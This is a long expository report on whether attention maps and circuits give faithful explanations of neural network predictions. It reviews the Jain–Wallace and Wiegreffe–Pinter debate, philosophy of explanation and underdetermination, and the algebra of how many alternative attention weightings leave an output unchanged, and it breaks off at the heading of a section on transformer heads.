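# Whether a plausible explanation of a model's output is the actual one

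## How attention models combine their inputs and what an explanation of a prediction claims

An explanation of a neural network's output describes what produced it, such as which input words mattered or which parts of the network carried out the computation. For networks that process text, researchers have often based these explanations on attention, a mechanism that gives each position in a text a numerical weight and adds the positions together in proportion to their weights. It is easy to colour the words by weight, and the darkest words then look like the reasons for the output.

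*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) shows two copies of a negative movie review ("what a waste of time"), each coloured by a different set of attention weights. A classifier trained to sort favourable reviews from unfavourable ones scored the review 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). The weights it computed highlight the word "waste". Jain and Wallace searched for and found another set of weights that highlights "was" instead. When they substituted these weights and left the rest of the network unchanged, the score was still 0.01.

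The map that highlights "waste" gives a sensible reason to call the review negative, while the map that highlights "was" does not. The classifier also actually computed the "waste" map, yet the score does not seem to depend on using it. Jain and Wallace concluded that highlighting words by attention is misleading, because the two words "cannot simultaneously be responsible" for the result. Whether this follows depends on what the attention weights multiply and on what someone claims by offering the map as an explanation.

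### From words to a score

The classifier first uses a lookup table to convert each of the T words in the review into a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. An encoder then processes these vectors in order and produces a new vector for each position, the hidden state h_t, where t runs from 1 to T. The encoder in the movie example is a bidirectional LSTM, a type of recurrent network that processes the text once from each end and carries information along. The hidden state at "was" may therefore contain information about "waste", even though the two words are far apart, and a weight on that hidden state applies to all the information it contains. For comparison, Jain and Wallace also trained classifiers whose encoder transforms each word separately, so that a weight on h_t applies only to word t.

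Next, a scoring function compares each hidden state with a query vector Q and returns a number s_t. (When the task is to answer questions about a text, Q represents the question.) A common choice is the scaled dot product, s_t = h_t · Q / √m, where m is the number of entries in a hidden state. The softmax function turns these scores into attention weights:

a_t = exp(s_t) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_T))

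Every weight comes out positive, and together they sum to one. The classifier uses them to form a single vector for the whole review, and a readout with parameters θ converts that vector into the prediction ŷ:

h_a = a_1 h_1 + a_2 h_2 + … + a_T h_T

ŷ = σ(θ · h_a)

With two classes, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

In an invented example, the review is "a total waste", the hidden states are the single numbers 0.5, −2 and −5, and θ is 1. The scoring function returns 0, 1 and 3. Their exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 20.09, which add up to about 23.8, so the attention weights are 0.042, 0.114 and 0.844. The weighted sum of the hidden states is 0.042 × 0.5 − 0.114 × 2 − 0.844 × 5, or about −4.43, and σ turns this into a score of 0.012. The review is negative, and most of the weight is on "waste".

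The readout receives only h_a, so any other weighting that produces the same h_a must give the same score. A text of ordinary length has a great many such weightings. From here on, an "alternative weighting" means a different set of attention weights that gives the same, or nearly the same, output.

However, the model computes its attention weights with a component that was trained together with the encoder and the readout, as Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) stress in *Attention is not not Explanation*, a reply to Jain and Wallace. The weighting that favours "was" gives the right number when inserted by hand, but nothing so far shows that the scoring function could have produced it.

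### Attention in a transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which has no recurrent encoder and is the design that current language models build on. The transformer multiplies the current vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at position i with the key at every position j using a scaled dot product, and softmax turns the results into weights a_ij. The output at position i is the sum of the values v_j, each multiplied by a_ij. Each position therefore has its own weighting of the text, whereas the movie classifier had one for the whole review. In a model that generates text, a mask sets the weights on later positions to zero.

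An attention head is one such computation. Vaswani and colleagues ran eight heads in parallel in each layer, joined their outputs, and followed them with a feed-forward network that processes each position separately. Their encoder had six such layers. Heads and feed-forward networks add their results to the vector already at a position, so that vector combines the contributions of many components. From the second layer on, the heads work on vectors that already include context, and the caution about "was" and "waste" applies to each of them again.

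Today's models have far more heads. Among the open models that *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) examines, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct has 5,120 (80 layers of 64) and Mistral-Large-Instruct-2407 has 8,448 (88 layers of 96). Every head computes a weighting for every position, so a language model's next word has no single attention map. Anyone who shows an attention map for that word has picked a head or averaged over several.

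In some recent designs, weights correspond even less directly to individual words. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open model, describes heads that work largely on compressed entries, each a blend of many neighbouring tokens (words or pieces of words), plus a short window of recent uncompressed tokens. Each head also has a learned extra term in the denominator of the softmax, so its weights on the text can sum to less than one, even to nearly zero. This is equivalent to assigning the missing weight to a dummy position whose value is zero.

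### Attention maps, importance scores and circuits

An attention map shows the weights over the text. It can hardly be wrong as a record of the computation, because the classifier did give the position of "waste" a large weight. But people who use such maps as explanations usually mean something stronger. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) treats heat maps as claims that some parts of the input are more relevant than others to the model's decision. The same reading appears well outside language research. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons* (2025), a physics paper, introduces the attention score between two tokens as a measure of how important one is to the other, though it also reports the controversy over that reading. The dispute is over whether a large weight at a position shows that the word there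 was important to the result.

Feature importance scores measure how the output responds to each word. The leave-one-out score for word t is the change in the prediction when the model is rerun without that word. A gradient score uses the derivative of the output with respect to the word's input, so it measures the effect of a very small change in that input. Jain and Wallace computed their gradients with the attention weights held fixed, which leaves out any influence a word has by shifting those weights. For the movie review, the rankings of words by gradient and by attention agreed only weekly, with a Kendall's τ of 0.29, where 1 means identical rankings and values around 0 mean unrelated ones. This disagreement does not show which method is at fault, and Jain and Wallace say explicitly that they do not regard importance scores as the ground truth.

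A circuit explains a network's behaviour by naming the components and connections said to produce it. Researchers treat the network as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and feed-forward blocks, with a connection wherever one component takes in another's output. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit operationally as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. The paper cites a circuit for greater-than comparisons in GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 12 layers, that keeps 68 of some 32,000 connections. A circuit can be wrong in more ways than a heat map, because it proposes a mechanism between word and output and a heat map does not.

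### Plausible and faithful explanations

All three kinds of explanation can convince a reader without being correct. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. Both terms are now standard in the field. Somewhat more precisely, an explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model relies on, meaning whatever takes part in the computation that produces the output. It is plausible if it fits the output and makes sense to a person, whether or not it is faithful.

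To show how a plausible explanation can differ from a faithful one, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the answers with the nicer-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though the highlights described nothing the model did. An explanation's usefulness to people therefore doesn't show that it is faithful. People's opinion of it doesn't either, because someone who could tell by looking whether it matched the model would not have needed it. Mistaking a plausible explanation for a faithful one can be harmful, as in their example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

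On these definitions, "waste" is clearly the more plausible explanation of the 0.01. It may or may not be the faithful one, and the definition of reliance alone is not enough to decide. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so every position in the review takes part in the computation, and people want to know how much each contributes. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out and will fail on some input.

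There is also no direct way to check whether an explanation is faithful to the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, notes that researchers assess faithfulness through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary by task or model. Anyone who has the network can print out every number in it, but it is hard to tell which short description of those numbers is right.

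Circuit researchers use "faithfulness" differently. Under the criteria Bayat Makou and colleagues list, a circuit is faithful if it reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task. A circuit might do that even if the full model gets its answer in another way, so in this report a circuit that reproduces the behaviour is said to *recover* it, and "faithful" is used only in the stricter sense.

### Ablation and patching

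To find out what a model relies on, researchers change something inside it and watch the output. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero or to an average value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses the term mean ablation for replacing the contribution at each position with its average there over a set of altered inputs. The choice of replacement matters because the component may never take the value zero in normal use. An average can have the same fault. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that the mean of points on a circle lies at the centre, where there are no points.

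Patching replaces a component's value on one input with its value on another. Suppose a model has learned to continue repeated sequences, so that after "A B C D … A B C" it produces D. We run it on that text and store the output of one head. We then run it on the same text with E in place of D, so that the right answer is E, but insert the stored output. If the model produces D instead of E, the head's output was enough, in that setting, to restore D. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, presents patching as the basic tool for causally testing a proposed circuit. Jain and Wallace's replacement of the attention weights is similar, but they found their replacement weights by search, whereas a patched value comes from running the network on a real text.

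### Distances between predictions and between weightings

To say that two weightings are "very different" and two predictions "the same", one needs a measure for each. Jain and Wallace use total variation distance for predictions, and Wiegreffe and Pinter follow them. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities of the possible answers:

TVD(p, q) = ½ (|p_1 − q_1| + |p_2 − q_2| + …)

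If one prediction is 0.01 positive and 0.99 negative, and the other is 0.02 and 0.98, the distance is ½ (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.01. The measure runs from 0 to 1, and with two classes it is the difference between the two positive scores. It is not very sensitive when a classifier is confident. If θ · h_a rises from −4.6 to −3.9, the score goes from 0.01 to 0.02, while an equal rise from 0 to 0.7 takes it from 0.50 to 0.67. A small distance between two predictions near 0 or 1 can therefore result from a fairly large change in the weighted sum.

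For two weightings a and b they use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each with the average of the two, m = (a + b)/2:

JSD(a, b) = ½ KL(a, m) + ½ KL(b, m)

The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(a, m) is the sum over positions of a_t ln(a_t / m_t), where a position with zero weight adds nothing. Suppose most of the weight moves from one word to another, with a = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and b = (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). Their average m is (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), and both Kullback-Leibler terms are about 0.31, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence is also about 0.31. If all the weight moves, from (1, 0) to (0, 1), both terms equal ln 2, and the divergence reaches its maximum of about 0.69, which is the same however long the text is.

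The Jensen-Shannon divergence does not depend on what is at each position. Moving the weight from "waste" to the neighbouring "of" gives the same divergence as moving it to a distant "was", even if the encoder has made the hidden states at "waste" and "of" nearly identical.

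## What follows when two explanations fit the same output

The review scores 0.01 with most of the weight on "waste", and it scores 0.01 again after someone moves most of the weight to "was". It is tempting to reason about a case like this in one of three ways:

1. The explanation reproduces the output, so the model relies on what the explanation describes.
2. A rival explanation also reproduces the output, so the model does not rely on what the original explanation describes.
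3. Nobody has refuted the explanation, so the evidence supports it.

All three are mistakes, and a machine much simpler than a neural network is enough to show why.

### Two programs that sum 1 to 100

Suppose someone asks a computer for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and it prints 5,050. It may have run a loop that added the numbers one at a time, giving running totals of 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on. Or it may have used a formula, multiplying 100 by 101 and halving the result. The computer has only one of these programs, and we don't know which.

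The formula fits the output exactly. If the computer used the loop, though, the formula is still the wrong explanation, because the computer did no multiplication. The loop fits equally well, so if fitting the output were enough to show that the computer relied on a method, we would have to conclude that it relied on both.

Suppose a computer uses a formula to add the numbers from 1 to 100, and a critic points out that a loop would also have printed 5,050. The critic is right, but the computer still used the formula. If the loop's ability to produce that result counted against the formula, the same reasoning would count against the loop, and we would have to conclude that the computer used neither.

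The step from "not refuted" to "supported" needs a little more care, because an explanation does gain something by surviving a test that could have gone against it. Say that before the run we give the loop a probability of 0.4, the formula 0.4, and a faulty program that adds only the odd numbers 0.2. The faulty program would print 2,500, so the 5,050 rules it out, and the loop and the formula each rise to 0.5. The formula is now more probable than it was, but its odds against the loop are the same as before:

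P(formula | 5,050) / P(loop | 5,050) = [P(5,050 | formula) / P(5,050 | loop)] × [P(formula) / P(loop)] = (1/1) × (0.4/0.4) = 1

In *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, a philosophical essay on testing theories of mental computation, Buller counts data as relevant evidence only if they give a reason to prefer one competing theory over another. By that standard, the output 5,050 is relevant as long as the faulty program is a candidate, but not once only the loop and the formula are left. Buller admits having no argument for this definition, and many philosophers would count any rise in probability as support. Under either definition, anyone who says that an output supports an explanation has to say which rivals it supports the explanation against.

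Other observations would tell the two programs apart. If we ask for the sum up to 1,000,000, the loop does 10,000 times as many additions, while the formula takes hardly any longer. If we stop the computer halfway and find 1,275 in its memory, the sum of the numbers up to 50, that points strongly to the loop. An unusual input might also distinguish them. For the sum from 1 up to −3, a loop that checks whether it has passed the end before adding anything returns 0, but the formula gives (−3 × −2)/2 = 3. So a claim that two programs give the same output always refers to some set of inputs.

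Rival explanations can't all be ruled out one at a time, though. LibreTexts' *Algorithms from Artifacts* points out that infinitely many algorithms can in principle compute any one mapping from inputs to outputs, and that describing just the known methods of sorting a list takes hundreds of pages.

### What one rival weighting refutes

When a second explanation fits the same output, the output alone is not enough to choose between the two. The second explanation also refutes the claim that the output required the first. For attention weights, this is the claim that any other weighting would have changed the output. Because that claim is universal, a single counterexample refutes it, even one that somebody searched for and chose because it worked.

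The claim that only one set of weights could have produced an output is easy to confuse with the more modest claim that slightly different weights would have changed it. Very different weights might produce the same output even if a small change to the weights would alter it, just as a hiker on a slope can be at the same height as places many miles away.

The same thing can happen with attention. In an invented review, the encoder has carried the negative information from "waste" over to "was", so the hidden states at both words are −5, and the hidden state at "movie" is 0. The classifier puts weights of 0.89 on "waste", 0.01 on "was" and 0.10 on "movie". The weighted sum is −4.5, which gives a score of 0.011. Swapping the weights on "waste" and "was" makes the weighting look completely different but leaves the score exactly the same. Moving just 0.10 of the weight from "waste" to "movie"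 is a much smaller change, but it raises the sum to −4.0 and the score to 0.018, an increase of more than half.

Researchers can learn whether small changes to the weights matter only by trying small changes. To test whether typical changes matter, they need weightings that nobody picked for their result. Jain and Wallace also ran something like the second test by shuffling weights at random, and that evidence bears on more than the universal claim.

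They also write that if attention weights explain a prediction faithfully, alternative weights ought to produce corresponding changes in it. This standard is very strict if it applies to every alternative. A student's exam marks affect her average, even though a different set of marks could produce the same average.

### Causes that were not needed

The strict demand seems to rest on the common idea that a result would not have happened without its real cause, but ordinary life has plenty of exceptions.

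Two passengers in different carriages pull the emergency handle at the same moment, and the train stops. Either pull alone would have stopped it, so neither was necessary. In overdetermination like this, two or more causes are each sufficient for the result. If a cause had to be necessary, we would have to say that neither passenger stopped the train.

In other cases, which philosophers call preemption, a backup cause is available but never acts. Someone sets alarms for 7:00 and 7:05, wakes to the first and switches both off. The first alarm caused her to wake, even though she would have been up in time for work without it. In *Causation* (1973), David Lewis analyses causes by asking what would have happened without them. Because of cases like this, he accepted that an effect need not depend directly on its cause.

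Whether a result depends on a particular cause also varies with how precisely we describe the result. Waking at 7:00 depends on the 7:00 alarm, but being awake by 7:30 does not. Similarly, a change may alter a classifier's score but leave its label as "negative".

Suppose a program adds the numbers from 1 to 100 with a loop and uses a formula as a backup only if the loop returns nothing. An investigator deletes the loop, still sees 5,050, and wrongly concludes that the loop was not used, although it produced the answer in every run before the deletion. Some components of language models behave like this backup, which makes ablation experiments harder to interpret.

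Jain and Wallace say that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the score. If being responsible means contributing, they can both be responsible, just as both passengers stopped the train. Jain and Wallace probably mean more than that, since they speak of what the output was *primarily* due to, and two words can't each be the main reason. But this shows only that at most one of the two maps is right, and the right one could still be the map that highlights "waste".

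The comparison with backup causes is only partly apt, because nothing in the movie classifier would have moved the weight to "was" if "waste" had failed. The "was" weighting played no part in the original run. Jain and Wallace added it by hand afterward, much as someone might write a loop on another computer to show that 5,050 can be produced in more than one way.

### "An" explanation and "the" explanation

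Wiegreffe and Pinter object on logical grounds that "Existence does not Entail Exclusivity," a phrase later authors often repeat. They argue that people who point to attention weights are offering *an* explanation of the prediction, not *the* explanation, so finding another one does not show that the first is false or meaningless. They add that alternatives should be expected. An average movie review in the dataset has 179 tokens, so there are 179 weights to adjust, and in a two-class task they all feed into a single number. The model still converges on one particular weighting.

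This is a good answer to anyone who argues that a rival refutes the original, but "an explanation" can mean two things. Each pull on the train is an explanation because both pulls were real causes. The formula for the computer is an explanation only in the sense that it is a candidate, and it is false if the computer has the loop. Someone who defends an attention map as "an explanation" may mean that the highlighted words were among several real causes, or only that the map is one of several explanations that fit the output. A rival is compatible with both claims, but only the first is about what the model relied on.

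Jain and Wallace acknowledge that their search may be finding alternative explanations that are also plausible, which would mean that attention gives "sufficient, but not exhaustive" reasons. They think this may be acceptable in some settings and a problem in others. They would prefer a model to highlight all the plausible explanations when there are several, though they allow that someone else might reasonably be content with one that is sufficient. In one place, they carefully conclude from the alternative weightings only that one cannot say the model made its prediction *because* it attended in a specific way. The computer example supports this claim about what the evidence permits, which is weaker than the paper's title, "Attention is not Explanation".

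How much a rival explanation counts against the first depends on what someone wants from an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that some definitions ask only for a plausible reconstruction of a decision, much as people can give a sensible account of why they did something without knowing what happened in their brains. Under such a definition, the argument from rival explanations fails, and testing an explanation means asking people whether they find it plausible, which Jain and Wallace did not do.

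Wiegreffe and Pinter grant that it is fair to ask for exclusivity if the aim is a faithful explanation. They write that if a model can produce very different sets of weights for the same prediction, then analysing its attention does not give an understanding of how it gets from inputs to outputs. This arguably concedes too much. A computer that can run either the loop or the formula still ran one of them, and a correct report of which one it ran would be faithful. That it could have run the other makes it harder to know that the report is correct, but does not make the report any less correct.

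### A legal model and its removal test

The "an, not the" argument is still in use. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that predicts which statutes apply to a legal case from its description. For each statute, three attention heads assign weights to the sentences of the description, and the explanation is made up of each head's highest-weighted sentence. The heads often agree, so this may be a single sentence. For example, when the model predicted the section of the Indian Penal Code on theft from a building, it picked out a sentence in which the complainant finds his storeroom open and his machinery gone.

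Unlike the movie classifier, this model encodes each sentence separately, so a weight on a sentence applies to that sentence alone.

Pawar and colleagues describe the 2019 dispute, treat Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply as a rebuttal, and say that their own attention scores "definitely provide some useful explanation". They still tested that explanation. They removed the highlighted sentences from each case and checked whether the model still predicted the statute, then repeated the check with only those sentences as input.

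On a collection of Indian cases, removing the highlighted sentences made the model drop the statute in 43.0% of 59,087 predictions, and those sentences alone were enough in 70.9%. The gap was much wider on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, where removing the sentences made the model drop the statute in only 12.2% of 1,657 predictions and the sentences alone were enough in 90.2%. Pawar and colleagues suggest this is because the European case descriptions are longer and repetitive.

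These counts give a minimum for how often the prediction was overdetermined, meaning that the highlighted sentences and the rest of the case would each have been enough to produce it. In the European cases, the model kept its prediction 1,455 times without the highlighted sentences and 1,495 times when given only those sentences. Both must have happened for at least 1,293 of the 1,657 predictions, or 78%. The same calculation gives at least 28% for the Indian cases.

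Many of these highlights are therefore "an explanation" in the sense that each marks one of several sufficient sets of sentences. It is less clear whether high attention weight is what sets these sentences apart, because Pawar and colleagues did not run the same test on sentences with low weights, which might also have been enough in a repetitive case file. Sufficiency also doesn't establish what the model relied on when it had the whole text, since a sentence that gets 5% of the weight in a long description gets all of it when it is the only sentence left.

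### How it could have happened and how it did

Philosophers of science have long distinguished explanations of why something had to happen from explanations of how it could have happened. William Dray drew this distinction in *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957). In his example, a radio commentator reports that a baseball player has caught a ball against a fence, about twenty feet above the ground. A listener can't see how this is possible until someone mentions a ladder that leads up to the scorer's platform. The ladder explains how the player could have caught the ball, but it doesn't show that he had to catch it.

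Carl Hempel replied in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965) that the listener is puzzled because of his beliefs about the situation, and that a good answer corrects or adds to those beliefs. On this account, whether a how-possibly explanation succeeds depends on what the person thought was ruled out, so it may succeed even if the player actually got up there some other way.

Carl Craver's *When Mechanistic Models Explain* (2006) distinguishes three kinds of model. A how-possibly model describes parts and activities that could produce a phenomenon, while a how-actually model describes the ones that do. Between them are how-plausibly models, which are consistent with what researchers know about the parts. A how-possibly model can be a valuable guide to research, and it may even reproduce all of a system's behaviour. But it does not yet explain that behaviour, because there is no evidence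 yet that the system produces it in the way the model describes.

On this scale, the loop is a how-possibly explanation of the 5,050 until someone looks inside the computer. It is unclear whether the "was" weighting is even a how-possibly explanation. It shows how the readout could have arrived at 0.01, but not that the scoring function could have produced such weights, and Jain and Wallace admit that they may be unlikely under that function. The "waste" weighting is a how-actually account of the weights, but only a candidate account of which words mattered.

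### Rival theories with the same predictions

Philosophers say that evidence underdetermines the choice between theories when it fits several that contradict one another. Psychologists had a long argument about this in the 1970s, over how people store mental images. Some held that an image is stored in a form like a picture, and others that it is stored as a set of abstract statements. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that no behavioural experiment could decide the matter.

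His argument is a recipe for building a rival. Suppose that a theory says the mind encodes a stimulus S as an internal representation E(S), changes it by an operation T, and produces a response by an operation D. Take any function f that translates each representation into another format without losing a distinction, so that its inverse f⁻¹ can translate back. The rival then has these parts:

E\* = f E, T\* = f T f⁻¹, D\* = D f⁻¹

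Applying them in sequence gives D f⁻¹ f T f⁻¹ f E(S). Each f⁻¹ f cancels, leaving D T E(S), the original theory's response.

Anderson applies this to experiments in which people see a tilted letter and judge whether it is normal or a mirror image. On the picture theory, the mind turns a grid of filled and empty squares in small steps until the letter is upright. On the rival theory, the mind holds a list of statements about lines and angles and changes the angles in equally small steps. Both theories need more steps for a larger tilt, so they predict the same increase in reaction time, provided each step in the rival theory takes as long as the corresponding step in the picture theory.

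Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions. One of the five fallacies he lists is to assume that statement-based models deserve the same credibility as image models if they can account for the same data. The same objection applies to attention. Jain and Wallace say that an alternative weighting with the same output is "equally plausible" as an explanation, but the output is only part of what we know, and we may have other reasons to think one explanation is more likely.

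Zenon Pylyshyn, who had argued for abstract statements in the debate, objected on different grounds. Pylyshyn (1988) writes in *Rules and Representations* that cognitive scientists call two theories weakly equivalent if they specify different mechanisms with the same input-output behaviour. Researchers also use the term strong equivalence, which concerns the steps by which a system arrives at its behaviour. Buller's definition requires that each intermediate state of one procedure correspond to exactly one state of the other, and that the system move between corresponding states in the same order. The loop and the formula are weakly equivalent on the sums from 1 upwards, but not strongly equivalent, because the loop goes through a hundred running totals that the formula never produces.

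By Buller's definition, Anderson's rival theories are closer to each other than the loop and the formula are, since every step of one has a counterpart in the other. Anderson accepts this, and says that at a useful level of abstraction the difference between such theories may hardly matter. Pylyshyn would object, because he thinks the form in which a system stores its information can be a fact about the system. He also insists that there can be a fact to test even when nobody knows how to test it, and that a claim is scientific as long as it is clear what would make it true.

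Anderson makes an exception for decisive physiological evidence. He writes that watching the brain work on pictures or on statements would seem to settle the issue, though he thought such evidence unlikely. We can inspect a neural network's internal values whenever we like, which rules out many of the rival explanations that troubled psychologists, but not all of them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) found that incompatible explanations of the same small networks all passed the usual tests, even though those tests examine internal values.

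Two different explanations can both be true. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as conflicting only if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. If an account of the computer's loop is true of a run, an account of the electrical currents in its chips can also be true of that run, but an account of the formula can't.

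### Choosing the best explanation

If several explanations fit, perhaps we should accept the best one. Gilbert Harman gave this way of reasoning its usual name in *The Inference to the Best Explanation* (1965). People often reason this way, as when a doctor who sees a rash and a fever settles on the diagnosis that best accounts for them.

The "best" explanation can mean the likeliest one or what Peter Lipton, in *Inference to the Best Explanation* (1991), called the loveliest, the one that would give the most understanding if it were true. When explaining a model, it is easy to mistake the loveliest explanation for the likeliest. The "waste" map is much lovelier than the "was" map because readers find it more sensible, but that counts as evidence only if we have reason to expect the classifier to work in a way that readers find sensible. Bas van Fraassen added in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989)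 that the best explanation anyone has thought of may be the best of a bad lot.

People often choose the simpler of two explanations that fit the same output, and Buller gives an example of how this can mislead. In a 1966 experiment, Saul Sternberg showed people a list of one to six digits and then asked whether a given digit had been on it. The efficient way to search memory would be to go through the list and stop at the digit. People took longer when the list was longer, but the digit's position on the list made no difference. They seemed to search the whole list every time, even after finding the digit, so someone who had assumed they stopped there because that was the simplest procedure would have been wrong.

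Simplicity could still help us choose between explanations. If we knew that training tends to produce simple mechanisms, we would have reason to favor a simple explanation of a trained network. That reason would come from what we knew about training, not from the explanation's elegance. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity could be enough to settle the choice, and ask whether one should really dismiss a completely different explanation because it has one more node.

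### Whether a useful explanation has to be true

One could also decide that the problem doesn't matter. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view, which they trace to the philosophers van Fraassen and Peter Achinstein, that explanations need to serve a purpose, such as prediction or control, and that more than one may do so. As an example, they cite a recent dispute over a method for locating variables inside networks. Critics argued that the method may activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Its defenders answered, among other things, that its explanations still let people predict and manipulate the network.

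The philosopher Owen Flanagan took a similar line about ordinary computers in 1984. In an example that Buller discusses, a computer returns 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for the inputs 1 to 5, and then 126 for the input 6. This fits the rule

(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n

but the programmer reveals that the computer really ends each calculation by adding 2n − n instead of n. Flanagan thought that we should probably accept both rules as genuine explanations, because it is too much to ask that an explanation refer to processes that really take place.

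Buller disagrees. Both rules give the right number, but as hypotheses about the computer they are true under different conditions, since only one of them involves computing 2n and then subtracting. He compares the case to astronomy, where Ptolemy's Earth-centred theory also accounted for the planets' apparent backward motion, but that does not lead astronomers to accept it alongside Copernicus's.

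A pragmatist might find a better example in the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics. These make identical predictions, though Méloux and colleagues think they posit different underlying entities. Pylyshyn draws the opposite lesson from much the same case. He says physicists do not argue over which formulation is correct because they make no claim that the planets contain the notation. But someone who says that a network computes a running total is making a claim about what happens inside it. Pylyshyn seems right about this, at least for explanations that identify parts of a network and describe what those parts do.

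The pragmatic view is still reasonable for some purposes. Either the loop or the formula correctly predicts that the computer will print 20,100 for 200. But control requires more knowledge than prediction. If a fault disables the computer's multiplication, the formula will fail but the loop will still work, so whoever repairs the computer needs to know which program it runs. Similarly, a lawyer using the legal model to find a relevant sentence to quote can use any highlight that makes sense, but needs an explanation that is true of the model to know whether it would still predict the statute if the court struck that sentence from the record.

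## Mathematical results on how many weightings give one output

Once the hidden states and the readout are fixed, counting the alternative weightings is a matter of algebra. Take an invented review with three words, "superb", "pleasant" and "slow". The movie classifier multiplies the weighted sum of the hidden states by θ, and it makes no difference if we multiply first and add afterwards:

θ · h_a = a_1 c_1 + a_2 c_2 + a_3 c_3, where c_t = θ · h_t

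Call c_t the contribution of word t. It is what the sum would be if that word had all the weight. Suppose the contributions are 3, 1 and −1. Then very different weights give the same sum:

| Weights on "superb", "pleasant", "slow" | Weighted sum |
|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 1.80 + 0.30 − 0.10 = 2.0 |
| 0.51, 0.48, 0.01 | 1.53 + 0.48 − 0.01 = 2.0 |
| 0.74, 0.02, 0.24 | 2.22 + 0.02 − 0.24 = 2.0 |

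In each case σ turns 2.0 into a score of 0.88. An attention map would show "pleasant" as half as important as "superb" in the top row, nearly as important in the middle row and irrelevant in the bottom row.

The rows differ by multiples of (1, −2, 1). Adding −0.09 times this vector to the top row gives the middle row, and adding 0.14 times it gives the bottom row. The total weight stays at one because 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, and the score stays the same because 3 × 1 + 1 × (−2) + (−1) × 1 = 0. Adding any multiple between −0.1 and 0.15 to the top row works equally well. Outside that range, some weight would be negative.

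With n words, a change to the weights must satisfy the same two equations: its entries sum to zero, and the products of its entries and the contributions also sum to zero. Each equation removes one dimension, leaving n − 2. The average movie review has 179 tokens, so its weights can change in 177 independent directions without affecting the score.

Weights that can change in many directions may still be confined to a small range. If the same three words give a sum of 2.9, close to the maximum of 3, the alternatives run only from (0.95, 0.05, 0) to (0.975, 0, 0.025). The exact weights are still not identifiable, since infinitely many sets fit, but all of them put at least 95% of the weight on "superb". So the output can settle a coarse claim about the weights, such as which word has most of the weight.

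### Cancellation and redundancy

In the table, the words move the score in different directions, and the changes cancel. Many weightings can also give nearly the same score when every hidden state contributes nearly the same amount. If the contributions are 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9, the weighted sum lies between 1.9 and 2.1 whatever the weights are, and the score lies between 0.87 and 0.89.

A simple bound covers both cases. Let δ be the total variation distance between two weightings. Since both add up to one, the weights that rise do so by δ in total, and the weights that fall do so by δ in total. The score changes most if all of that weight moves from the word with the lowest contribution to the word with the highest. Therefore

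|change in θ · h_a| ≤ δ × (largest c_t − smallest c_t)

For contributions of 3, 1 and −1, the range is 4. Moving 0.3 of the weight from "superb" to "slow" lowers the sum by 1.2, which equals the bound. For contributions of 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9, the range is 0.2, and the same move changes the sum by only 0.06.

Shuffling the weights at random helps to distinguish cancellation from redundancy. The weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 can go on the three words in six orders, and with contributions of 3, 1 and −1 these give sums of 2.0, 1.6, 1.4, 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Only the original order gives 2.0, so finding other weightings with that sum takes a deliberate search. When the hidden states are redundant, any shuffle gives about the same score. The two cases also mean different things for an explanation. Under cancellation, most changes to the weights change the score, and only special combinations preserve it.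 It hardly matters which position the weight is on when the states are redundant, because each position already summarises the text.

The hidden states of recurrent encoders seem prone to redundancy. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured how closely these states point in the same direction. Their measure, conicity, is the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all of them, so it equals 1 when all the states are aligned. Across 14 datasets, conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77. For movie reviews it was 0.69, compared with 0.08 for vectors pointing in random directions. On several datasets, shuffling the attention weights changed the predictions very little.

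Mohankumar and colleagues then trained encoders with an extra penalty on conicity. For movie reviews, conicity fell to 0.08, accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 88.5%, and shuffling the weights changed the outputs considerably. This supports their diagnosis, but it makes attention more informative only in the new model, not in the original one. Conicity is also only a rough guide to the bound above. An average cosine of 0.69 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so the vectors can still differ substantially, and the measure ignores their lengths. How much reweighting can change the score depends on how much the hidden states differ in the one direction that the readout uses.

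### The proof for transformer heads

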